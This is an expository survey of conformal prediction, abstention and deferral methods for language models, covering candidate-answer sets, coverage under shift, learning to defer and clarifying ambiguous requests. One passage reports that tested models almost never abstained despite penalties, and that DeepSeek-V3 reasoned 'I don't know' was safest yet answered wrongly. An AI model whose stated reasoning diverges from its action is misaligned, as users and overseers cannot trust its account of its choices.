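Quach and colleagues tried several ways of scoring a set. The simplest counted the samples drawn so far, another used the quality of the best answer in the set, and another added up the quality of all the answers. These scores don't have to be probabilities. In one of their news examples, the algorithm stopped after the ninth sample because the sum had passed 1.02. That number is meaningful only because calibration shows how often sets built by stopping there contain an acceptable answer.

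"Conformal Language Modeling" explains the stopping rule with a toy case. Suppose that samples are independent and each has the same known chance p of being acceptable. The chance that k samples all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the algorithm needs the smallest k for which this is at most ε. If p is 0.3 and ε is 0.1, the algorithm should draw seven samples, because the chance that all of them fail is 0.118 with six samples and 0.082 with seven.

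Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes this rule too optimistic. Suppose p is 0.5 for half the questions and 0.1 for the other half. The average is still 0.3, but seven samples fail on 24% of questions instead of 8%, and almost all of those questions are hard. Getting the failure rate down to 10% takes 16 samples. Since nobody knows p for a new question, Quach and colleagues choose the thresholds by testing them on real data.

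### Testing the thresholds

Their guarantee has two parts:

P( P(the set contains an acceptable answer, given the calibration data) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the tolerated failure rate, and δ is the tolerated chance that the calibration set yields thresholds that exceed that rate. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the designer can be 95% confident that the chosen thresholds will work for at least 80% of new questions. This guarantee is stronger than that of split conformal prediction, which holds only on average over calibration sets.

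To check a threshold setting, the designer runs the algorithm on the calibration questions and counts the failures, meaning the sets without an acceptable answer. The designer then calculates how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were ε. With 100 calibration questions and ε = 0.2, the expected number of failures is 20. The chance of 12 or fewer is about 0.025, so a setting with 12 failures passes at δ = 0.05. A setting with 13 failures also passes, at 0.047, but one with 14 fails, at 0.080, even though it missed only 14% of the questions and the designer would accept 20%. A larger calibration set requires less margin. With 1,000 questions, a setting that missed nearly 18% would pass.

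The three thresholds can be combined into a great many settings, and testing them all at 0.05 would let some bad ones pass by luck. If 20 settings each had a true failure rate of 20% and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be about 60%. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of tests, but with 20 tests a setting would then pass only if it failed on at most nine of 100 questions.

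Quach and colleagues use a less wasteful correction. They use part of the calibration data to find promising settings and rank them from most to least likely to pass. They then test the settings in that order on the rest of the data, each at the full 0.05 level, and stop at the first one that fails. The procedure can accept a bad setting only if it accepts the first bad one on the list, which has a chance of at most 5%.

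If several settings pass, the algorithm uses the one with the best combination of short lists and few wasted samples, meaning samples drawn after an acceptable answer has already appeared. If no setting passes, the procedure returns nothing, because it can't guarantee that failure rate. This can happen when the calibration set is too small or the model can't produce acceptable answers often enough.

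### Results on X-rays, news and trivia

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, drawing up to 20 samples per question. For chest X-ray reports, they combined an image model with GPT-2 small and accepted a report if a labeling program gave it the same 14 labels as a radiologist's report. For news summaries, they used T5-XL and accepted a summary if it had enough word overlap with a human one. For trivia questions from TriviaQA, they used LLaMA-13B and required an exact match with a reference answer, ignoring case, articles and punctuation.

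"Conformal Language Modeling" repeated each experiment 100 times with different random splits of the data, and the average failure rate never exceeded the target. The choice of confidence score mainly affected efficiency. On TriviaQA, scoring a set by its best answer's score or by the sum of its answers' scores gave sets less than half as large as counting samples did, averaged over the range of failure rates tested. On the two tasks with longer outputs, counting samples gave sets of competitive size, but scoring by the best answer generally wasted fewer samples.

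The guarantee is only as meaningful as the test of which answers are acceptable. In one X-ray example, the algorithm stopped at a report that, according to Quach and colleagues, placed scarring in the right lung instead of the left. The report counted as acceptable because the 14 labels don't record the side. The example also used a tolerated failure rate of 0.7, which is far too high for a hospital. A calibration test that rejects some good answers but never accepts a bad one is less harmful, because the guarantee still holds, though the sets will be longer than necessary.

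The models are old. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and LLaMA-13B from early 2023, so the set sizes are a poor guide to what a current assistant would need. The algorithm works with any model that can produce varied samples. But a model trained with an all-or-nothing score may keep producing the same answer, and 20 copies of an answer give no better coverage than one.

### Picking out the reliable sentences

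Even if a set of long reports contains an acceptable one, the reader may not know which parts of the others to believe. Quach and colleagues therefore add a second procedure that splits every report into sentences, scores each sentence for confidence and highlights those above a threshold. They calibrate the threshold with the same kind of test, so that for at least a chosen share of questions, every highlighted sentence is correct.

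Highlighting nothing would meet this standard, so of the thresholds that meet it, the procedure picks the one that highlights the most sentences. In the scarring example, it highlighted statements that recurred across the samples, such as a normal outline of the heart and surrounding structures, and left out the scarring. For a harder X-ray, it highlighted nothing. Scoring sentences with a classifier trained to judge them individually recovered more of the human report than scoring them with the language model's own probabilities.

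The test of correctness is a weak point here too. A sentence counted as correct if its word overlap with some sentence in the human report scored at least 0.4. "There is an effusion" and "there is no effusion" score 0.75, although they contradict each other. The guarantee therefore covers similar wording rather than medical accuracy.

### When none of the samples is acceptable

Trimming a list cannot help if the model never produces an acceptable answer. Several papers from 2026 address this problem.

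In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) first estimate the lowest failure rate that any list could achieve. They draw a fixed number of samples for every calibration question and count the questions with no acceptable sample. If 300 of 2,000 calibration questions have no acceptable answer among 20 samples, the estimated minimum is 300/2,001, or about 15%, so promising a failure rate of 10% would be pointless.

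If the designer accepts a 20% failure rate instead, the method picks the strictest confidence threshold that produces at most 399 failures among the 2,000 questions. The limit is 399 rather than 400 because the method counts the new question as a failure, to be safe. Since 300 failures are unavoidable, trimming the lists can lose the acceptable answer on at most 99 more questions. This guarantee, like that of split conformal prediction, holds on average over calibration sets and has no separate δ.

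Li and colleagues tried this on six sets of questions, including medical and financial ones, with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. When the target was below the floor, coverage generally fell short of it. Above the floor, coverage stayed close to the target or exceeded it. Acceptable answers were often among the 20 samples even when the model's single best answer was wrong, which is the main argument for offering a list. Drawing more samples lowered the floor, but each extra sample helped less than the one before. Merging answers with nearly the same meaning shortened the lists.

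Changing the confidence score had little effect on whether the guarantee held, but it changed the length of the lists. Calibrating on 10% of the data instead of half gave similar results, which is encouraging for designers who have few questions with known answers.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, divide the failures into two kinds. A sampling failure means that no acceptable answer appeared among the samples. A selection failure means that one did appear but the method trimmed it from the list. If s is the chance of a sampling failure and t is the chance of a selection failure when sampling has succeeded, the overall failure rate is

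s + (1 − s) × t

For example, Llama-3.1-8B had a sampling failure rate of 4.9% on TriviaQA with five samples. If the trimming step fails at most 10% of the time, the overall failure rate is at most 14.4%. To keep the overall rate at 10%, the designer would need to limit trimming failures to about 5%. Separating the two rates also helps the designer see which step to improve. More samples or a better model can reduce the sampling failure rate s, while only a longer list or a better confidence score can reduce the trimming failure rate t.

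The value of s depends heavily on how a program decides whether two answers match. Hu and colleagues mostly used a similarity score between 0 and 1. As an alternative, they used a model that checks whether one answer implies the other without contradiction. With the same language model and the same questions, the sampling failure rates were:

| Test of a match | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
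| Similarity above 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Similarity above 0.6 | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Similarity above 0.7 | 13.5% | 7.6% |
| Implication without contradiction | 17.8% | 10.7% |

A designer could therefore report a failure rate of 1% or 18% for five samples from the same model, depending on the test. The choice of test affects the failure rate here more than quadrupling the number of samples does. A larger model also helped. Under the implication test, Llama-3.1-70B had a sampling failure rate of 6.9% with five samples.

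For the trimming step, Hu and colleagues measure how rare the reference answer is among the samples. An answer that appears in four out of five samples scores 0.2, and one that never appears scores 1. An earlier method, ConU, drops calibration questions with no acceptable sample, so the remaining questions are easier than the ones users will ask. MiRD keeps them, so its threshold is at least as high as ConU's and its lists are at least as long.

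As a result, if more than 10% of the calibration questions score 1 and the designer wants t to be at most 10%, the threshold rises to 1 and the method no longer trims anything. The guarantee for this step also assumes that the scores of reference answers in calibration behave like the scores of acceptable samples on new questions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is stronger than ordinary exchangeability. In their experiments, failures stayed below the guaranteed limits for all eight models.

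### How low the ceiling can be

In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) calls a question matchable if at least one sampled answer matches the reference answer. Coverage can't exceed the share of matchable questions, however long the lists are, and Azizi shows how restrictive this limit is on hard questions.

Azizi's method has the model write five rewordings or clarifications of each question and answer each one ten times, then groups the 50 answers by meaning. It lists the groups from most to least common until their combined share of the answers passes a threshold, which is looser for questions where the answers disagree more. The target was 90% coverage on six sets of questions, with three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters.

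Coverage reached 90% in only two of the 18 combinations of model and question set. In 16 of the 18, coverage exactly equaled the share of matchable questions, which means the lists included a right answer whenever the samples did. Coverage was between 68% and 81% on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it was between 21% and 37%, and the lists contained only about two answers on average. A reader might reasonably think that such a short list meant the model had narrowed the question down, but the right answer was usually missing.

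A larger model from the same family helped only a little. The share of matchable questions rose from 61% for Qwen3-8B to 66% for Qwen3-32B, and Qwen3-32B reached only 37% on SimpleQA. These are all small models by the standards of late 2026, and an assistant with more knowledge or a search tool should have a higher ceiling, but someone would still have to measure that ceiling before promising 90%.

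One response is to offer the guarantee only for questions the model can probably answer. Azizi trained a simple classifier to predict from a question's wording, before any sampling, whether it would be matchable. Average coverage was 0.74 on the questions the classifier accepted and 0.65 on all questions. These are different groups of questions, so the higher figure doesn't mean the lists got better.

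The classifier's mistakes put a new limit on coverage. Coverage on the questions it lets through can't exceed 80% if 20% of them are not matchable, and with a tolerated failure rate of 10%, it is guaranteed only to be at least 70%. Predictions learned from one model's results worked almost as well for another model's, which suggests that the same questions were hard for both models. However, Azizi tested this on the same questions used for training, so it's unclear how well the predictions would work on new topics.

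Another approach, proposed in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), is to keep sampling as long as each new sample sufficiently reduces the "missing mass", the total probability of answers that haven't appeared yet. The classical Good–Turing method estimates this from the samples themselves, as the share whose answer has appeared exactly once. If appendicitis appears in six of ten samples, a urinary stone in three and Crohn's disease in one, the estimate is 0.1.

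A small missing mass means that the model is unlikely to give a new answer, but the answers it has already given may all be wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer in every sample, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero. In Azizi's tests, given one question whose reference answer was missing and one whose reference answer was not, the estimate ranked the two correctly 55% of the time, little better than chance. A detector that Azizi trained for the purpose did so 78% of the time.

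Azizi also used the detector to add a label meaning "none of these" to some lists. Average coverage rose to 0.92 if the label was counted as correct whenever the reference answer was missing from the samples. But the detector had to add the label to 46% of the lists, and it was right in only 57% of those cases. A rule based on the Good–Turing estimate added it to 88% of lists, which made the label almost uninformative.

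A designer who can't reach the desired coverage can accept more failures, draw more samples, use a better model, or not offer a list for some questions. Conformal abstention uses similar methods to decide when to decline to answer, and conformal linguistic calibration uses them to make an answer less specific.

### When the guarantee fails

All these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions. Quach and colleagues note that their assumption rules out conversations, in which each message depends on the ones before it. This is a serious limitation for a chat assistant, since guarantees calibrated on isolated questions don't cover later messages in a conversation.

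Coverage can fall sharply when the population changes. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an example from kidney disease, using conventional risk models rather than language models. The target was 90%, but coverage was only 22% to 25% on patients from a different database. Two of the models still gave a single answer for nearly every patient, and so were confidently wrong about roughly three quarters of them. According to the paper, a sudden fall in coverage is useful as a warning that the model is being used on the wrong population. However, the operator can detect the fall only after learning the right answers for some of the new patients.

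Language models have a similar problem when the subject changes. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) calibrated on one subject in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and tested on another. Averaged over five models, an earlier method missed the right answer 14.4% of the time with lists of 2.17 answers, while theirs missed it 11.9% of the time with lists of 1.80. Their method uses a different confidence score, which measures how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty about an answer at each stage of its internal processing. They claim that ranking answers better makes the lists less fragile, but not that it restores the guarantee.

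The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the temperature (the constant that divides the model's raw scores) and the numerical precision (which companies often lower to save memory). On MMLU-Pro, coverage across eight small models averaged 90.2% when these settings matched those used in calibration and 63.9% when they differed, with a worst case of 50.8%.

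For example, suppose two answers have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 1, and calibration at that temperature sets a cutoff of 0.1. The assistant then lists both answers. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.98 and 0.02, so the assistant drops the second answer even though the model itself hasn't changed.

The effect varied considerably across models and question sets, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target. The designer can correct for this by recalibrating whenever the settings change. For cases where the designer can't know the settings in advance, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under each possible setting and using the loosest threshold, which preserves the guarantee but makes the lists longer.

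Other models can have a similar effect. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated models on questions they answered alone, then showed them the same questions with messages from other supposed AI agents. When the agents all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. It didn't fall when the agents disagreed with one another or when they all gave the right answer. Standard corrections for shifting data didn't fix this, because they rely on detecting a change in the questions, and here only the probabilities the models gave to the answers had changed.

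## Declining to answer and handing over to a person

A set of candidate answers helps only if it is short and usually contains the right one. An assistant that can't produce such a set can abstain or defer to a person. Its designer needs a rule for choosing which questions the assistant shouldn't answer itself, and a good rule considers more than the model's uncertainty.

### Selective prediction

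In selective prediction, each answer gets a confidence score and the designer sets a threshold. The assistant gives the answers that score at or above the threshold and abstains on the rest. The result is described by the answer rate, which is the share of questions answered, and the error rate among the answered questions.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and someone checks the answers. Each row below shows the effect of setting the threshold at that row's confidence, so the assistant answers that question and all those above it.

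| Confidence | Answer | Answer rate | Error rate among answered | Wrong answers given, as a share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.92 | right | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.88 | wrong | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.85 | right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.80 | right | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 0.70 | right | 70% | 14% | 10% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 80% | 25% | 20% |
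| 0.45 | right | 90% | 22% | 20% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Plotting the error rate against the answer rate gives a risk–coverage curve. The curve generally rises as the assistant answers more questions, but not smoothly, because each right answer lowers the error rate. A designer who can accept errors in 15% of answers would choose a threshold of 0.70, and the assistant would answer seven questions. With a limit of 10%, it could answer only three, because of the one mistake made at 0.88 confidence.

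A better confidence score would help, but only up to a point. As Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, explains, a model that is wrong on a share μ of all questions must decline at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of them to bring the error rate among its answers down to α. Even a perfect score, which ranks every right answer above every wrong one, can't do better. The model in the table is wrong on 30% of questions, so a limit of 10% requires it to decline at least 22%, or three of the ten. It actually has to decline seven, and the other four are the price of poor ranking. In Kotte's tests, five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters were wrong on 44% of TriviaQA questions on average, which means declining at least 38% of them. A stronger model would need to decline fewer.

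A model can also have reason to abstain when a question has no answer, such as one asking for the date of an event that never happened. A score that detects such questions is a poor guide to whether the model will answer an ordinary question correctly. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and could not guarantee an error limit below 31% for any of them using an answerability score alone.

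### Conformal abstention

A threshold that worked on ten past questions may fail on new ones. Conformal abstention applies the methods of the previous section to build in a margin for luck. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, took a model's standard answer, sampled ten more, and had the model judge how many of the ten meant the same thing. That count was the confidence score. They then chose the lowest threshold for which

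(w + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration questions, w is the number of those that the assistant would answer wrongly at that threshold, and α is the chosen limit. With the ten questions above and α = 0.2, one wrong answer is acceptable (2/11 is 0.18) but two are not (3/11 is 0.27), so the assistant would answer seven questions. If a new question comes from the same source, the chance that the assistant answers it wrongly is at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets.

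They tested this with Google's Gemini Pro on puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, given where witnesses saw them that day. With a limit of 10% and 3,200 calibration questions, the assistant abstained on about 12% of questions and answered about 8% wrongly. Scoring by the probability of the whole answer did considerably worse on these puzzles, where answers were often long, but about as well on trivia questions with short answers.

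The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the assistant declined. An assistant that answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets 10 of them wrong stays within a 10% limit, although half of its answers are wrong. Someone who has received an answer would want to know the error rate among answers.

The error rate among answers is harder to guarantee. The conformal proof depends on the last column of the table only ever rising as the threshold falls. The error rate among answers can rise or fall, so the lowest threshold that meets the target may do so by luck. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed a case in which an earlier rule of this kind exceeds its target. Their own method starts from a strict threshold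 that separate data have shown to be safe, then lowers it to allow a limited number of extra answers. On three sets of questions, this let the assistant answer more than the strict threshold alone did, though the method was very cautious when the strict threshold had little safety margin.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) develops another option. Its method leaves a safety margin, as Quach and colleagues do when they test thresholds for candidate sets, but counts errors only among the questions the model answers.

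A change of subject can break these guarantees too. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. In 14 of the 16 cases where the model's overall error rate was above the target, the error rate among the questions it answered was still above the target.

### Learning to defer

Whether an assistant should defer to a person depends on how likely the person is to be right, not only on how uncertain the assistant is. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved that deferring whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right produces the fewest errors, if all mistakes are equally bad and consulting the expert is free.

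Suppose a clinic's assistant handles two kinds of case. For typed descriptions of abdominal pain, the assistant is right 60% of the time, and the doctor on call, who sees only the same message, is right 50%. For photographs of moles, the assistant is right 90% of the time and a dermatologist 97%.

| Case | Model right | Person right | Defer if confidence is below 0.8 | Defer if the person is likelier to be right |
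|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 60% | 50% | Defer | Answer |
| Mole | 90% | 97% | Answer | Defer |

The two rules disagree on both kinds of case. With 100 of each, the confidence threshold gives 50 + 90 = 140 correct diagnoses, and the comparison gives 60 + 97 = 157. If the dermatologist's time also matters, the assistant should defer only when the gain in accuracy outweighs the time used. If each referral counts as a tenth of an error, the moles should stay with the model too, since the dermatologist's accuracy is only 0.07 higher.

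*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) also argues that ambiguity is a reason to defer only when it favors the expert. Deferring on low confidence can still work well if the expert is about equally good at everything. But *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which studies handing over from one model to a more expensive one, finds that this can fail when the second model is good at only some of the questions, or when the questions are so noisy that the second model does no better than chance.

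Mozannar and Sontag teach a model when to defer to an expert by adding "defer" to its list of possible answers. Training rewards the model for choosing the right answer, and also for choosing "defer" in cases that the expert got right. An ideally trained model then gives each option a probability proportional to its chance of being right. If the best diagnosis for a mole has a 0.90 chance of being right and the expert has a 0.97 chance, the model gives that diagnosis a probability of about 0.46 and "defer" about 0.49, so it defers. This training also lets a small model use its limited capacity for cases that the expert handles badly, rather than for cases it will pass on anyway.

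The method requires records of the expert's past decisions, and those can go out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose reliability changes over time, as a tired doctor's might.

### Systems that have to act

If someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the robot can't act on both interpretations. It has to pick one or ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a system called KnowNo. A language model proposes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction sets a cutoff. If only one option is above the cutoff, the robot does it. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

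For example, if the cutoff is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot asks. If the instruction mentions plastic and the plastic bowl's probability rises to 0.95, the robot goes ahead.

The coverage guarantee then becomes a guarantee about completing the task. If the right action is in the set, either the robot does it or the person picks it, so the robot fails only when the set leaves out the right action. This assumes that the person always chooses correctly and that the robot can physically carry out the chosen action.

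Tasks with several steps need a further adjustment because each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks, scoring each task by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step, so that the success rate applies to whole tasks. In simulations and on real robots, KnowNo achieved the chosen success rates with 10% to 24% less human help than the alternatives they tried.

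KnowNo asks for help when several options remain, whether or not the person's reply would improve the outcome. More recent work on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, tries to estimate that improvement directly. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026), Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues give the example of an agent that confidently judged a patient with Alzheimer's disease to be healthy. A rule based on the agent's confidence would have accepted this judgment, but a clinician could have supplied further tests that changed the diagnosis.

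A missed-support error occurs when the agent acts alone although help would have materially improved its output. The designer limits the share of such cases that the agent may miss, and the agent asks for help as rarely as that limit allows. For example, if help would improve 100 out of 1,000 tasks and the limit is 10%, the agent may act alone on ten of those 100. The best policy is to ask whenever the probability that help would improve the output is above a threshold.

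Estimating this probability is difficult because an agent that acts alone never finds out whether help would have mattered, so the algorithm also asks for help on a small random share of the tasks it would otherwise do alone. Kiyani and colleagues tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical diagnosis, household planning, database questions and math. The algorithm asked for help far less often than the model did when deciding for itself, and missed a similar or smaller share of the cases where help would have mattered. But the error measure doesn't count cases where bad advice turns a right answer into a wrong one, so the method is best suited to reliable helpers.

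### What models do when wrong answers have a stated penalty

It would be simpler to tell the model the penalty for a mistake and let it decide when to abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tried this in *Honesty over Accuracy* with 11 frontier models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They told the models that a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost c points, and asked them to maximize their expected score. They set c to 1, 5, 25 or 100. Under Chow's rule, a model should answer at c = 100 only if it is more than 99% sure.

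The models almost never abstained on grade-school math problems, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. None abstained on any of the 1,273 medical exam questions, although they got between 6% and 36% of them wrong. At a penalty of c = 100, even a model with 6% wrong answers averages about −5 points per question, while always answering "I don't know" scores 0. On one math problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote in its reasoning that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong answer.

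Stating a penalty had more effect on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 5% of them with no stated penalty and on 21% at c = 100, the largest increase of any model but still much too small. These models are now at least a year old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

### Training models to abstain

Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that the penalty has to be part of training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the same scores as rewards: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −c for a wrong answer. They trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on hard competition math problems, using a different penalty for each copy.

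| Penalty c in training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 is worthwhile because it nearly halves the wrong answers and loses less than one right answer per hundred questions. Compared with no penalty, a penalty of 10 removes about 9 wrong answers and 26 right ones per hundred questions. That is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. In that case, the model trained with a penalty of 10 would average 0.35 points per question, and the model trained without a penalty would average −0.26.

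If the penalty is too high, a model can learn to abstain on everything, as a smaller model did in a separate experiment on logic puzzles when trained with c = 20.

Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one model to adjust to whatever penalty the user states by randomly varying the penalties in its prompts. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalty, compared with 34 for the separate models. They also arranged the separate models in a cascade, which queries the most cautious model first and moves to a less cautious one each time a model abstains. The cascade got 90% of the math problems right with an average of 1.6 queries per problem, while a majority vote over 16 answers from the model trained without a penalty got 91%. The cascade still answered 10% of the problems wrongly, so its main benefit is that it needs less computation.

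Developers can instead train a model to report its confidence, and let each user set a threshold. An earlier method, RLCR, rewards each stated confidence separately for being close to 1 when the answer is right and close to 0 when it is wrong. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this pushes confidences toward the extremes. In practice the model also settles on a few round numbers such as 0.9, and a threshold can't separate answers with the same confidence.

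Their method, CARE, compares answers to different questions. In the main experiments it pools 384 recent answers and sorts them by confidence. It then finds the threshold that allows the most answers within a given error limit, as in the table of ten questions. A right answer earns a reward for being above the threshold and loses the same amount for being below it, and the opposite applies to a wrong answer. The size of the reward is

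|confidence − threshold|^p

where p is a setting that the developer chooses. With a threshold of 0.5 and p = 2, a right answer with confidence 0.7 earns 0.04, and one with confidence 0.3 loses 0.04. CARE repeats this for several error limits, and adds rewards for using a wide range of confidence values.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and measured what share of questions it could answer with an error rate of at most 5%. On math problems, the answer rate rose from 0.8% with RLCR to 42.4% with CARE, while overall accuracy stayed at 73.1%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, it rose from 34.7% to 74.7%. When they trained on HotpotQA and tested on other subjects, the answer rate rose from 12.3% to 23.6%.

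By Kotte's formula, a model with 73.1% accuracy can answer at most about 77% of questions at a 5% error rate, so CARE reaches a little more than half of that maximum on math. Its gains were less consistent with a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, which could answer only 0.7% of math questions at the 5% limit but 37.7% at a 10% limit. When the smaller model was trained on HotpotQA, CARE did worse than RLCR on other subjects at the 5% limit (5.0% against 7.8%).

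### When a list is better than abstaining or deferring

When an assistant abstains, the user loses any partial information it could have given. For the patient with a 0.6 chance of appendicitis and a 0.3 chance of a urinary stone, "I can't tell" leaves out that two conditions account for nine cases in ten. A list would include this information, but the patient can't work out at home which condition it is.

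Suppose, as before, that a right answer earns 1 point, a pair that includes the right answer earns 0.65, and any error loses 1 point. Committing to appendicitis then has an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20, and naming both conditions has one of 0.9 × 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.485. If a doctor who can examine the patient is right 95% of the time, deferring has an expected payoff of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, minus a deduction for the doctor's time and any delay. Deferring is therefore better than naming both conditions if that deduction is less than about 0.42 points. But if the doctor sees only the patient's message and is also right 60% of the time, deferring is worth at most 0.20, and naming both conditions is better even with no deduction.

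The delay depends partly on how many other questions the assistant defers, since each one lengthens the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this congestion among experts when the system must also learn during use how accurate its language model is. When the queue is long and the patient can't wait, a list with advice on what to watch for may be the most useful reply.

It's also easy to overestimate how much a person will add. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared the errors of people and language models on forecasting and social-science questions and found them positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed weakened the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. A person who is right 80% of the time overall might therefore be right only 60% of the time on questions that are hard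 for a model, and the decision to defer should depend on the lower figure.

Abstaining makes most sense when the model's probability is spread over so many answers that a list would be of little use, and nobody better informed is available. If a suitable person is available, the assistant can defer to them and send its candidate answers along with the question, so that they can use what the model knows. But the list may lead the person away from a correct judgment. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to limit this risk. The person first names the answers they consider plausible, and the AI system replies with a revised set, over as many rounds as the person likes. The designer sets one limit on how often the system may drop a right answer that the person had included, and another on how often it may fail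 to add a right answer that the person had missed.

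## Ambiguous requests: list the readings, ask, or assume

Deferring to an expert doesn't help when the uncertainty is about what the user meant, since only the user knows that. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) uses the example request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", in which the budget could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. The database queries for these two readings differ by one pair of parentheses. Suppose the database has 40 horror films, five of them with a 20M budget, and six thrillers with that budget. Applying the budget to both genres returns 11 films, while applying it only to thrillers returns 46.

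The assistant can run both queries and label each result with the reading it assumes, ask whether the budget applies to both genres, or proceed with the likelier reading and say which one it chose.

### What each response costs

Two labeled results take longer to read than one. If the assistant asks a question, the user has to reply and wait. A stated assumption takes almost no extra time when it is right, but when it is wrong, the user has to notice and correct it. For example, a user who gets 11 films when 46 match what they meant may not notice that 35 are missing, because all 11 fit the request as they meant it.

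Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put these costs into one formula:

accuracy − α × (number of clarifying questions) − β × (words in the final answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, α is the cost of asking a question, and β is the cost of each word. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user meant the budget to apply to both genres, and that each answer takes 30 words. Berant and colleagues don't model a stated assumption, but it fits the same arithmetic if a correction costs as much as a question and the user has to read the wrong answer as well as the right one. With three pairs of costs from their experiments, the expected scores are:

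| Response | α = 20, β = 0.1 | α = 2, β = 0.7 | α = 20, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess without saying so | 67 | 49 | 49 |
| Answer both readings | 94 | 58 | 58 |
| Ask which | 77 | 77 | 59 |
| State an assumption | 90 | 72 | 67 |

Listing is best when reading takes little effort and an extra turn takes a lot, as might be true for someone at a large screen. Asking is best when extra words are a burden but extra turns are easy, as in a spoken conversation. When both are a burden, the assistant should state an assumption, because the user has to correct it only 30% of the time. But this assumes that the user catches every mistake. If they catch only half, the score for assuming in the last column falls from 67 to 58, slightly below asking.

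A wrong assumption does much more harm when the assistant acts on it. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that is told "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. Its Model Spec therefore tells the assistant to work out which actions depend on such assumptions.

### Why lists stop working as readings multiply

With β at 0.1, each extra reading adds 30 words and subtracts 3 points, while a question subtracts 20 points however many readings there are. Listing the readings is therefore better than asking when there are seven or fewer, and asking is better when there are eight or more. A request can easily have eight readings, because the numbers of readings for separate ambiguities multiply. The film request has eight if it is also unclear whether 20M is an exact figure or an upper limit, and whether it is in dollars or euros. One message could ask about all three ambiguities.

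As with a list of diagnoses, the assistant can leave out unlikely readings. At 3 points per reading, those are the ones with less than a 3% chance of being intended. Saparina and Lapata limit their lists to five readings, which covers most cases in existing datasets, and suggest that asking may be better when there are more than five.

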